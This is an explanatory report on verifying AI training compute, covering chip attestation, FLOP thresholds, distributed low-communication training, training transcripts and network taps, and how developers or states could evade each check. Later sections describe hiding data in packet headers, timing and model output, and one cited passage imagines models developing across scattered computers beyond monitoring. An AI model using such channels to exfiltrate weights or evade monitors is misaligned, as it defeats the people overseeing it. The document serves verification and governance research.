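# Proving that no unattested chips contributed to an AI training run

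## What attestation proves and what it leaves open

Attestation lets a computer chip produce a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, which others can check remotely. It is mainly used in cloud computing, where customers who rent a machine want to know that the hardware is genuine and that the machine's owner has not altered the software. AI governance researchers have become interested in attestation because it might let a company or country show outsiders how it trained an AI model without handing over the model.

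Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), working together for months. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Some rules depend on that total. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's rules, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that all three relied on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every run it should have.

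Attestation can help a good deal in showing that a developer's claims about its chips are accurate, but much less in showing that the developer disclosed every chip it used. A developer could show that 20,000 chips did what it claims they did and still have used others. The hard part is showing that no unattested chip, meaning one that gave no valid attestation for the work in question, contributed to the training run.

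### How a chip attests

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has published outlines of its procedure. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in some of the rest by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU. It goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the silicon. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only a dedicated security processor inside the GPU can read it. The signing itself uses a second key, the attestation key, which the chip derives from its built-in identity.
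2. When the GPU starts up, it checks that NVIDIA has signed the firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) and refuses to run anything else. This is secure boot. The chip also measures what it loads, which means computing a hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the software changes.
3. The verifier, meaning the party that checks the claim, sends a request containing a random number. The chip returns a report with its measurements and that number, signed with the attestation key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
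4. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own, which shows that the key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for authentic hardware and firmware, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. The result is a pass or a fail.

Secure boot limits what can run on the chip. Measurement only records what the chip loaded, so the verifier has to decide whether to reject it.

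The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The training program starts on the server's main processor, so NVIDIA's attestation service combines the GPU's report with a second one from that processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the processor must be an Intel or AMD model that can run a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off environment whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this exchange typically happens once, at startup. That is sensible for protecting a customer's secrets, since the customer only needs to know that the machine is sound before sending them, but it provides only a thin record of a training run that lasts three months.

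Software can also change after launch. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how. (TEEs are trusted execution environments, the general name for these sealed-off areas.) An attacker who takes over the operating system can swap programs while the machine is running, and a setting that nobody thought to measure can change what the software does.

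A passing report establishes that a genuine chip, with known firmware and settings, had loaded known software by a certain time. It does not include a running total of the computing done. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that it does not give the machine's location.

Supporting a claim about training takes another layer, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a workload certificate. The chip signs a record that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. The full version would have to recognize model weights and data even when the owner has disguised them, and nobody has solved that yet.

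Quite a few current chips can attest. NVIDIA supports attestation on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. Google extended its security hardware to its AI chips, called TPUs, starting with the sixth generation. AMD (2026) lists secure boot and attestation as features of its Instinct MI350P. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei and Graphcore have also built or announced something similar.

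The units that can be attested as a whole are small compared with a large training run. On Blackwell, one confidential virtual machine can include up to eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 treats a rack of 72 as one secure unit. A run on 100,000 GPUs would therefore involve 12,500 eight-GPU machines or nearly 1,400 racks, each with its own attestation evidence.

### Why valid reports do not add up to a complete account

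If all 12,500 sets of evidence arrive and pass, the verifier knows something about 100,000 chips. But a chip's report doesn't depend on whether other chips exist. The evidence would be the same if another 5,000 chips had contributed to the run, so no amount of it can show whether they did.

An attested machine can refuse to exchange data with any machine that has not attested. Google does something like this in its system for serving AI models privately, where the trusted machines attest to each other before they communicate. In a training run, this would stop an unattested chip from joining the cluster, but the developer could still do part of the work elsewhere beforehand and bring in the result as a file, such as a partly trained model.

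A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose an auditor compares every entry in a firm's books with its bank statements and they all match, but a third of the firm's income goes to an undisclosed account at another bank. The books are correct but incomplete, and rechecking the entries would not reveal the missing account. The auditor would need different evidence, such as an unexplained payment into the known account or a list of every account in the firm's name. Checks on AI chips use both approaches, by monitoring what reaches a training run over the network and by keeping registries of who owns each chip.

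Gloria Z frames completeness more practically, as an upper bound on undeclared computing. This computing could come from chips nobody is tracking. It could also come from known GPUs, because an attestation covers one virtual machine and the hardware's owner can start another without monitoring. In her example, a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations per second, and hides 1% of its capacity, or 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it would take about 116 days (she rounds to 100) to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. She lists this problem among those with "no settled design".

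Baker and colleagues sketch a fix for known chips. If secure boot were permanent, the approved system software could make the chip issue a certificate for everything it runs, and the owner could not delete or withhold any of them. A gap in a known chip's record would then be evidence in itself. This doesn't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about. For those, they consider a design in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a license from the verifier, which would soon make a hidden cluster useless. But this depends on tamper-proofing that faces major technical problems. The verifier would also still have to find chip factories and any clusters that predate the feature, which is much of the original task.

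### Four kinds of unattested chip

Chips end up without a valid attestation for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Even an honest owner cannot produce signed attestations for some chips. These include NVIDIA's data-center GPUs from before Hopper and, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* notes, its consumer cards, including those of the current Blackwell generation.

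Other chips can attest but have the feature turned off. NVIDIA ships its GPUs with confidential computing disabled, and owners may have innocent reasons not to enable it. In NVIDIA's own tests of a large language model on Blackwell Ultra hardware, enabling it reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%. The full mode also disables the performance counters that engineers use to tune their code, although a separate developer mode restores them. NVIDIA has a fleet-monitoring service that can check GPUs daily or on demand, but it is "opt-in, customer-installed", and its attestation works on Vera Rubin and Blackwell but not on Hopper. Baker and colleagues apply a stricter standard for a treaty, counting it as tampering to turn off an optional secure boot, and they want doing so to leave traces that an inspector can find.

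Attestation also does not detect chips at a site the verifier does not know about, even new Blackwell GPUs that would pass every test. Attestation begins with a request, and nobody sends one to these chips.

Finally, if someone has compromised a chip's hardware, the chip can return a report that looks valid but shouldn't be trusted. Baker and colleagues call the track record of such hardware security features mixed at best.

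The number of chips that cannot attest will fall as owners gradually replace old hardware, and a law could require owners to keep attestation turned on. Neither change helps with chips at an unknown site, which is why much of the problem is finding and counting chips.

### Three claims of different size

"No unattested chips" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

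The run-level claim is that no unattested chip contributed to a particular model. A developer might want to prove this to a customer or a safety evaluator, to show that it trained the model the way it said it did. The proof needs a history of everything that went into the model: the starting weights, the data (including any generated by another model) and every machine that worked on it. If that history is complete, it does not matter how many other chips the developer has.

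The owner-level claim is that a company did no training on unattested chips. A regulator would want this claim proved, because a rule with a threshold does little if a company can declare one run and hide another. Proving it requires counting all the chips the company owns or rents and accounting for what they did. Cloud providers' billing records are a good starting point, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates them as usable today but incomplete, because each provider sees only its own customers and the records don't cover chips on a company's own premises.

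The territory-level claim is that nobody in a country, or in the world, did training above a set size on unattested chips. A treaty partner would want proof of this, since a state that limits its own AI development needs to know that its rival has not moved the work to an unmonitored company. Proving it requires a count of every AI chip in the territory. In Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, the ones that treaties need most are also the least mature.

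Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A company could prove the run-level claim for the model it sells while training a second model on unattested chips in another building. It could also truthfully say that it trained nothing on unattested chips, even if it built its model from weights that another firm trained on them.

### Where the problem sits in a full verification scheme

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, worked out what a state would have to check to verify an international agreement on AI. In their scheme, a prover (the party making the claim) declares its large computing clusters and how it used them, and a verifier tests the declarations. They count computing as "large-scale" if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide verification into four subgoals.

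| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | What attestation could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work happened as declared | Signed certificates for each workload |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code follow the rules | Signed results of tests run on the chips |
| 2.A | Known data centers did no large unreported work | Certificates for everything a chip runs, if secure boot is permanent |
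| 2.B | There are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips | Nothing, unless every chip needs a license to run |

Attestation is most useful for subgoals 1.A and 1.B, which concern correctness. The claim that no unattested chips took part falls mostly under 2.A and 2.B, which concern completeness. Baker and colleagues further divide 2.B into undeclared clusters inside known data centers and standalone clusters. An inspector already in the building might find an undeclared cluster there, but finding a standalone one means searching a whole territory. The claim also depends on 1.A, since a developer can lie about where a model's starting weights came from without hiding any chips.

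A prover who wants to cheat will target the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Excellent attestation in declared data centers therefore helps little if the search for undeclared ones is poor. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat can also split the work between unreported jobs in a known data center and a hidden site, with each part too small to notice. They suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that the overall rule allows. For a rule that applies from 10^25 FLOP, the accounting at known sites and the search for hidden ones would each have to be able to detect 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

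## How much undeclared computing would matter

No inspection can rule out a single hidden chip, but one chip could not train a large model. The verifier first has to decide how much undeclared computing to rule out, how quickly to detect it, and how sure to be. Nuclear inspectors have set similar targets for decades.

### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" rather than every missing gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs more work before it is usable.

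The deadline comes from the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if its factories were ready and tested. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The agency plans how often to inspect using the detection time, which is the time available to catch a step toward a bomb. It can also set a required probability of detection. It plans separately for a state that takes a significant quantity all at once and for one that takes a little at a time, because different checks catch each.

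Critics think the quantities are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a technically advanced state could make a 20-kiloton weapon from 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. If these estimates are right, inspectors could meet their target and still miss enough material for a bomb.

A verifier of AI training could use the same approach, with FLOP in place of kilograms. But a hidden chip's total grows every day, unlike 8 kg of plutonium, so the verifier has to set the amount and the deadline together.

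### From chips to FLOP

The basic calculation is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

The peak rate is how many operations a chip can do per second, and utilization is the share of that peak that training achieves in practice. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose someone runs 1,000 of them at 40% utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

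1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

With 10,000 chips, the total is about 3 × 10^25.

An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and developers can use either for training. The MIRI treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. With the assumptions above, it would take about 18 days.

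Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. It would also ban post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training. Other proposals are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four set thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

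The table converts these figures into H100s, using 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization throughout.

| Total FLOP | Where the figure comes from | H100s needed over 90 days | H100s needed over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts, Scher and colleagues | 3 | 1 |
| 10^23 | Post-training ban, Scher and colleagues | 32 | 8 |
| 10^24 | Training ban, Scher and colleagues | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 3,200 | 800 |
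| 10^26 | Reporting under the revoked US executive order | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Largest training runs, as estimated in late 2025 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^27 | Highest ban compared by Koopmanschap and Barten | 320,000 | 80,000 |

The largest runs may well have grown since late 2025, but a better model does not always take more computing to train. According to *AI software progress*, the research institute Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

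One reference point for how much undeclared computing would matter is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. Training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden H100s could perform in 90 days. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their proposed ban a little below that.

Their draft also allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents at any unmonitored site, which looks very strict next to the largest runs. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and models trained at that scale have not caused a catastrophe. The main argument for such a low limit is that better algorithms could let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

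### How soon the verifier must find it

The closest equivalent to a conversion time is how long the hidden chips need to reach the threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, 3,200 H100s need 90 days and 32,000 need nine. A verifier that takes a year to find a hidden site must therefore be able to detect sites with as few as about 800 chips, while one that takes three months only needs to detect sites with at least 3,200. With Baker and colleagues' halved thresholds, these minimums fall to about 400 and 1,600.

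A cheat could also run a small number of undeclared chips for a long time. A hundred H100s running for three years would do nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. This is like diverting plutonium a little at a time, and a verifier that assesses each quarter separately would miss it.

Finding undeclared chips after the run has finished is not much help for a treaty, because the owner may already have copied the model elsewhere. The verifier has more time to check the run-level claim because it is about the past, as long as the records survive and nobody relies on the answer before it is ready.

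### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given ability by improving algorithms and data, so a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP permits a more capable model every year.

The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls over time. Researchers can measure how fast by looking for later models that match an earlier one's ability with less training, which is one of the methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). For some time the usual estimate was that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three such estimates, all around 3× to 4× a year.

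More recent work has made the answer less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, concludes that the requirement falls severalfold each year, and "possibly even ten times or more". It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gives the highest figure. For each level of ability, the analysis fits a line through each model that reached it with less computing than any before. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60× a year, but the weights are subjective, and the median slope gives about 16×.

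Over three years, these rates have very different effects on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Fall over three years | FLOP for the same ability | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 H100s for 90 days |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10^22 | 3 H100s for 90 days |
| 60× | 216,000× | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1 H100 for 32 hours |

The 60× row is hard to take literally. It measures how quickly others catch up to a level already reached, when they can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's output. That pace may not last three years, especially under a treaty that stops the strongest models from improving. But even the 3× rate is a serious problem, because after three years it cuts the number of chips a hidden site needs from 3,200 to about 120, which fit in fifteen ordinary eight-GPU servers.

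Small operations may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000×, but for runs of about 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only 20×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of a method worth 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25 FLOP. This is only mildly reassuring, because 10^16 FLOP is one millionth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft.

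Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by 7.2× on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and a verifier might get little warning of the next jump.

A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but then the verifier would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. They think the search mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to conceal the site. That many H100s could already do 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect a tolerable system of checks to survive only a few years of threefold gains, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

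### Whether scattered chips can be pooled

All of this assumes that the hidden chips are at a single site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step. This requires very fast connections and is the main reason developers put the chips in one building. If chips at many small sites could work together over the internet, a verifier could no longer ignore a site just because it is too small to train a large model by itself.

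Low-communication training makes this possible by having the sites talk less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. SparseLoCo is a later method that also sends much less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model parameters, θ. It trains its own copy on its own data for 30 steps without contacting the others.
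2. Each site works out how far its copy has moved: Δ = θ − θ_site.
3. In DiLoCo, the site would share all of Δ. In SparseLoCo, it adds what it held back in earlier rounds, picks the 64 largest values out of every 4,096 and rounds them to two bits each. It saves most of the remainder for later rounds. This cuts the data by a factor of more than 146.
4. The sites average these updates and all apply the same change: θ_new = θ − α × average, where α sets the size of the step. Then they start again.

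The result was a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone could join, and each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20, and an average of 16.9 took part in each round. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and then about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

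A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. By that rule, the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft and about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs.

The comparison with LLaMA-2 is also loose. The two models had different data and training recipes, and Lidin and colleagues say their comparisons are "not fully controlled". They did not train the same 72-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how much the method reduced quality.

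Going from 20 participants to thousands would also make downloads much slower, because each participant downloads everyone else's update. At the stated compression an update is about 2 GB, so a round of 20 means downloading nearly 40 GB. Doing that in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second, but the paper gives a limit of 500 megabits, which perhaps applied to each GPU. With 2,000 participants, the download would be about 4 TB and take around two hours at the same speed, for 20 minutes of computing. A central server could combine the updates first, but that would give investigators a single place to look.

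Memory is another obstacle. Each site has to hold the whole model and the data structures used to train it, which take up more than 10 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory.

Other low-communication results are also at modest scale. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement from Google DeepMind, cuts the bandwidth needed by about a factor of 100. Google DeepMind trained real models of up to 4 billion parameters, only simulated the larger sizes, and said the number of participating copies still needed study. Clark, in *Import AI 398*, a newsletter on AI research, is more impressed by the trend. He imagines powerful models developing across a thousand or more scattered computers, out of sight of the systems meant to monitor them, and thinks this will happen by default.

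Training across thousands of tiny sites remains unproven, but a government that wanted to cheat would not need that many. Twenty hidden sites with 1,600 H100s each could do 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, if the distributed training method works as well with large sites and larger models as it did with eight-GPU machines. Nobody has publicly shown that it does, but it would need no more participants than Covenant-72B had. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run. A cautious verifier should apply its threshold to the total across all hidden sites, not to each site separately.

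The MIRI draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", but the verifier still has to discover that the sites are connected.

### Uses that need much less

Some valuable work needs far less computing than a full training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them using less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research program would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

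Post-training takes little compute too. Thirty-two H100s could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. Hidden chips could also generate or filter training data for a declared run, which would look normal to anyone inspecting only that run.

Small amounts of undeclared computing matter most for the claim that no unattested chips contributed to a particular run. An undeclared 10^22 FLOP is 0.01% of a 10^26 FLOP run, but it could noticeably change the model if it went into the final stage of training or into choosing the data. To rule out contributions that small, a verifier has to look at what entered the run, because searching for hidden chips cannot rule them out.

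## Tracing what reached an attested run from outside

Chips in another building can contribute to an attested run only if something they produce reaches it over a cable, on a disk or in an engineer's memory. A verifier can therefore test the run-level claim by tracing what came in. This works well for some kinds of contribution and badly for others.

### What outside chips can contribute

Outside chips could train the weights (the numbers that make up a model) that the run starts from. They could compute weight updates during the run, as scattered machines did for Covenant-72B. They could write text for the new model to learn from. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training favors the attempts that score well, they could generate some of the attempts or score them. The developer could also have used outside chips for earlier experiments to find out which methods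 work.

| Contribution | Rough size | What a full record of the attested run would show |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 TB for a trillion parameters | The import, if the record has to begin with random weights |
| Weight updates during training | 1 TB each, or about 27 GB compressed | The import, if the verifier re-runs the affected steps |
| Machine-written training data | 4 TB per trillion tokens | The text, but not the computing behind it |
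| Scores or sample answers | A few bytes to a few kilobytes each | The scores and answers, but not the model that produced them |
| Lessons from experiments | A few pages | Only the settings the developer chose |

The 1 TB figures assume one byte per parameter, and the compressed figure assumes the compression method used for Covenant-72B. The text figure uses the average of four bytes per token from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design brief.

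A verifier can check for imported weights and updates by repeating the training arithmetic. If the attested chips did all the training, the same data and code should produce the same weights, but an imported weight or update leaves a step that nobody can reproduce. Imported data, scores and know-how are harder to trace, because the arithmetic on the attested chips is correct whether or not outside chips helped produce them.

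### Training transcripts

An early and detailed proposal for checking the arithmetic came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind). The developer would keep a training transcript, consisting of the data in the order the model saw it, the code and its settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The check would go like this:

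1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly freezes it and hashes the piece of the model in its memory. In Shavit's example, each chip does this about once every ten days. The developer cannot predict when, so it cannot swap in fake weights beforehand.
2. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript. Ideally it commits to the data and settings before training starts, when it does not yet know what weights they will produce.
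3. The verifier picks some segments of the run, each lying between two neighboring checkpoints. On a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the developer supplies the real data and weights for those segments.
4. The cluster repeats the training from the first checkpoint of each segment and compares the result with the second. The verifier also asks for the weights behind the chips' hashes and checks that they fit the transcript.

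Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier has to sample. If outside help affected a fraction f of the segments and the verifier re-runs k random ones, the chance of hitting at least one affected segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments. If outside help affected 5% of them, re-running 45 at random would find it with 90% probability. If it affected only one, re-running 45 would find it less than 5% of the time. Random re-running is therefore likely to catch a steady stream of updates but likely to miss a single import.

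Checking also takes a lot of computing for large models. Forty-five segments out of 1,000 is 4.5% of the training, which for a 10^26 FLOP run is more computing than DeepSeek-V3 needed in total. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed for each check, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints, and one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, including the data needed to resume training, takes more than 10 TB.

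*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. The main test uses the fact that, for a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts it better than other text of the same kind. If a checkpoint does not show this effect for the data that supposedly led to it, something is wrong with the training record.

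They trained a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and simulated several ways to cheat. In one, the transcript switched to a different training run halfway through, as it might if a developer imported partly trained weights. The weights jumped abruptly at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the text from before it. In another simulation, fake checkpoints smoothed over such a jump, but testing for memorization with 1% of the data still exposed them.

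Undeclared data was harder to find. When Choi and colleagues added it to one segment, the memory test did not detect it, since a verifier can only test for text it knows about. The weights did change by a suspicious amount in that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. But the researchers concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected.

The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any re-runs. To save compute on re-runs, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a suspicious segment on its own cluster with more frequent checkpoints, so that the verifier can check only small pieces of it.

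These results are encouraging, but the models were very small. The memory effect got stronger with size, up to the 1 billion parameters tested, but the researchers describe their methods as "not provably robust". Baker and colleagues still list detecting data or code designed to fool partial re-running as an open problem. Two runs of the same training on the same hardware also give slightly different results, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and a small deliberate change to the weights could fall within that tolerance.

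Both proposals also have trouble with reinforcement learning. The model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. This gap is larger now than it was in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a standard part of training the strongest models.

More recent methods check smaller pieces of the training or use mathematics instead of re-running it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning (a common kind of post-training) that divides the model into blocks of layers and records hashes at the boundaries between them. A customer can later check selected layers at selected steps, which is much less work than re-running a whole segment.

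The mathematical route is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November survey of such systems, explains that they can prove each training step and then fold the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. It says the natural place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the approach can also work for the largest runs.

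The survey also covers a less compute-intensive proof, which certifies that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs an auditor picks. The compute it needs does not grow with the number of training steps. However, it cannot show whether outside chips contributed, because a model with imported weights could reach the same score.

### A chain from random weights to the final model

Proofs or re-runs of single steps become much more useful when they join up. Call the hash of the weights after step t h_t. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds a chain in which each step has a proof that ties together the hash before it, the committed data and the hash after it:

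h_0 → h_1 → h_2 → … → h_T

Each step must begin with exactly the weights the previous step produced. If a developer brought in weights from another cluster at step 5,000, the hash at the start of that step would differ from the one at the end of step 4,999. A system then folds all the step proofs into one, which a verifier can check without going through the whole chain.

A developer could start the chain from a model that outside chips had already trained, and the rest of the chain would still be flawless. Checking whether the starting weights look random is too weak a test, because an attacker can choose weights that pass it but are still close to the desired model.

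Choi and colleagues solve this by leaving the developer almost no choice. The starting weights come from a public random-number generator G, and its seed s comes from the training data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

W₀ = G(s)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of training data, H is a hash function, ∘ means joining the results end to end, and W₀ is the set of starting weights. The developer can choose r, a 32-bit number, to run the same data more than once with different seeds. This allows about 4.3 billion possible starting points, far too few to find one that happens to resemble a trained model. The seed also sets the order of the data, so changing one bit of one document would change both the order and all the starting weights.

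If a verifier has checked the starting weights and has a proof of every training step, it can rule out imported weights, including updates that arrive in the middle of training. If it re-runs a sample of steps instead of relying on proofs, it can only conclude that imports are unlikely. When a model builds on an earlier one, the verifier also needs the earlier model's chain of training records, which nobody kept for most existing models.

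But the chain does not rule out imported data. In the formula, each dᵢ is just a string of bytes, and text that a hidden cluster generated has as valid a hash as text from a nineteenth-century novel.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A transcript is the developer's own account of the run. Network monitoring gives the verifier separate evidence of what crossed the cluster's boundary. The designs differ in detail but share five steps:

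1. **Isolate the cluster.** All data has to pass through a few monitored links, and guards, cameras and inspections make sure there are no others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends strict partitioning and data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. It considers these proven technologies, although it has in mind data centers that run finished models.
2. **Record everything.** Devices on the links, called network taps, copy all the traffic.
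3. **Commit to it.** The taps hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, which it timestamps. The developer stores the data itself. A hash does not reveal the data, but the developer can no longer change it without being caught.
4. **Challenge a random sample.** The verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer has to produce the data that match them.
5. **Re-run it.** In a sealed facility, a computer repeats the declared calculation on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded outputs.

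*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to score the last step. A permitted calculation should predict each piece of output, and the better the prediction, the less room there is to hide the results of secret work in that output. The design keeps the developer's data confidential in one of three ways: the developer re-runs the calculation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier re-runs it inside one that the developer controls, or the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements.

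*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the taps. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other side made. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of the light going to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also blocks some ways of hiding data in ordinary traffic. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's header with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing.

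What remains is the text that the AI model itself produces. Because of small rounding differences, a re-run does not match the original output perfectly, and someone could hide a message in the mismatches. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much room this leaves when the verifier knows the random seed. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues derive about 0.1 bits per token, or roughly 0.5% of what the text could carry without checks. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to:

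200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

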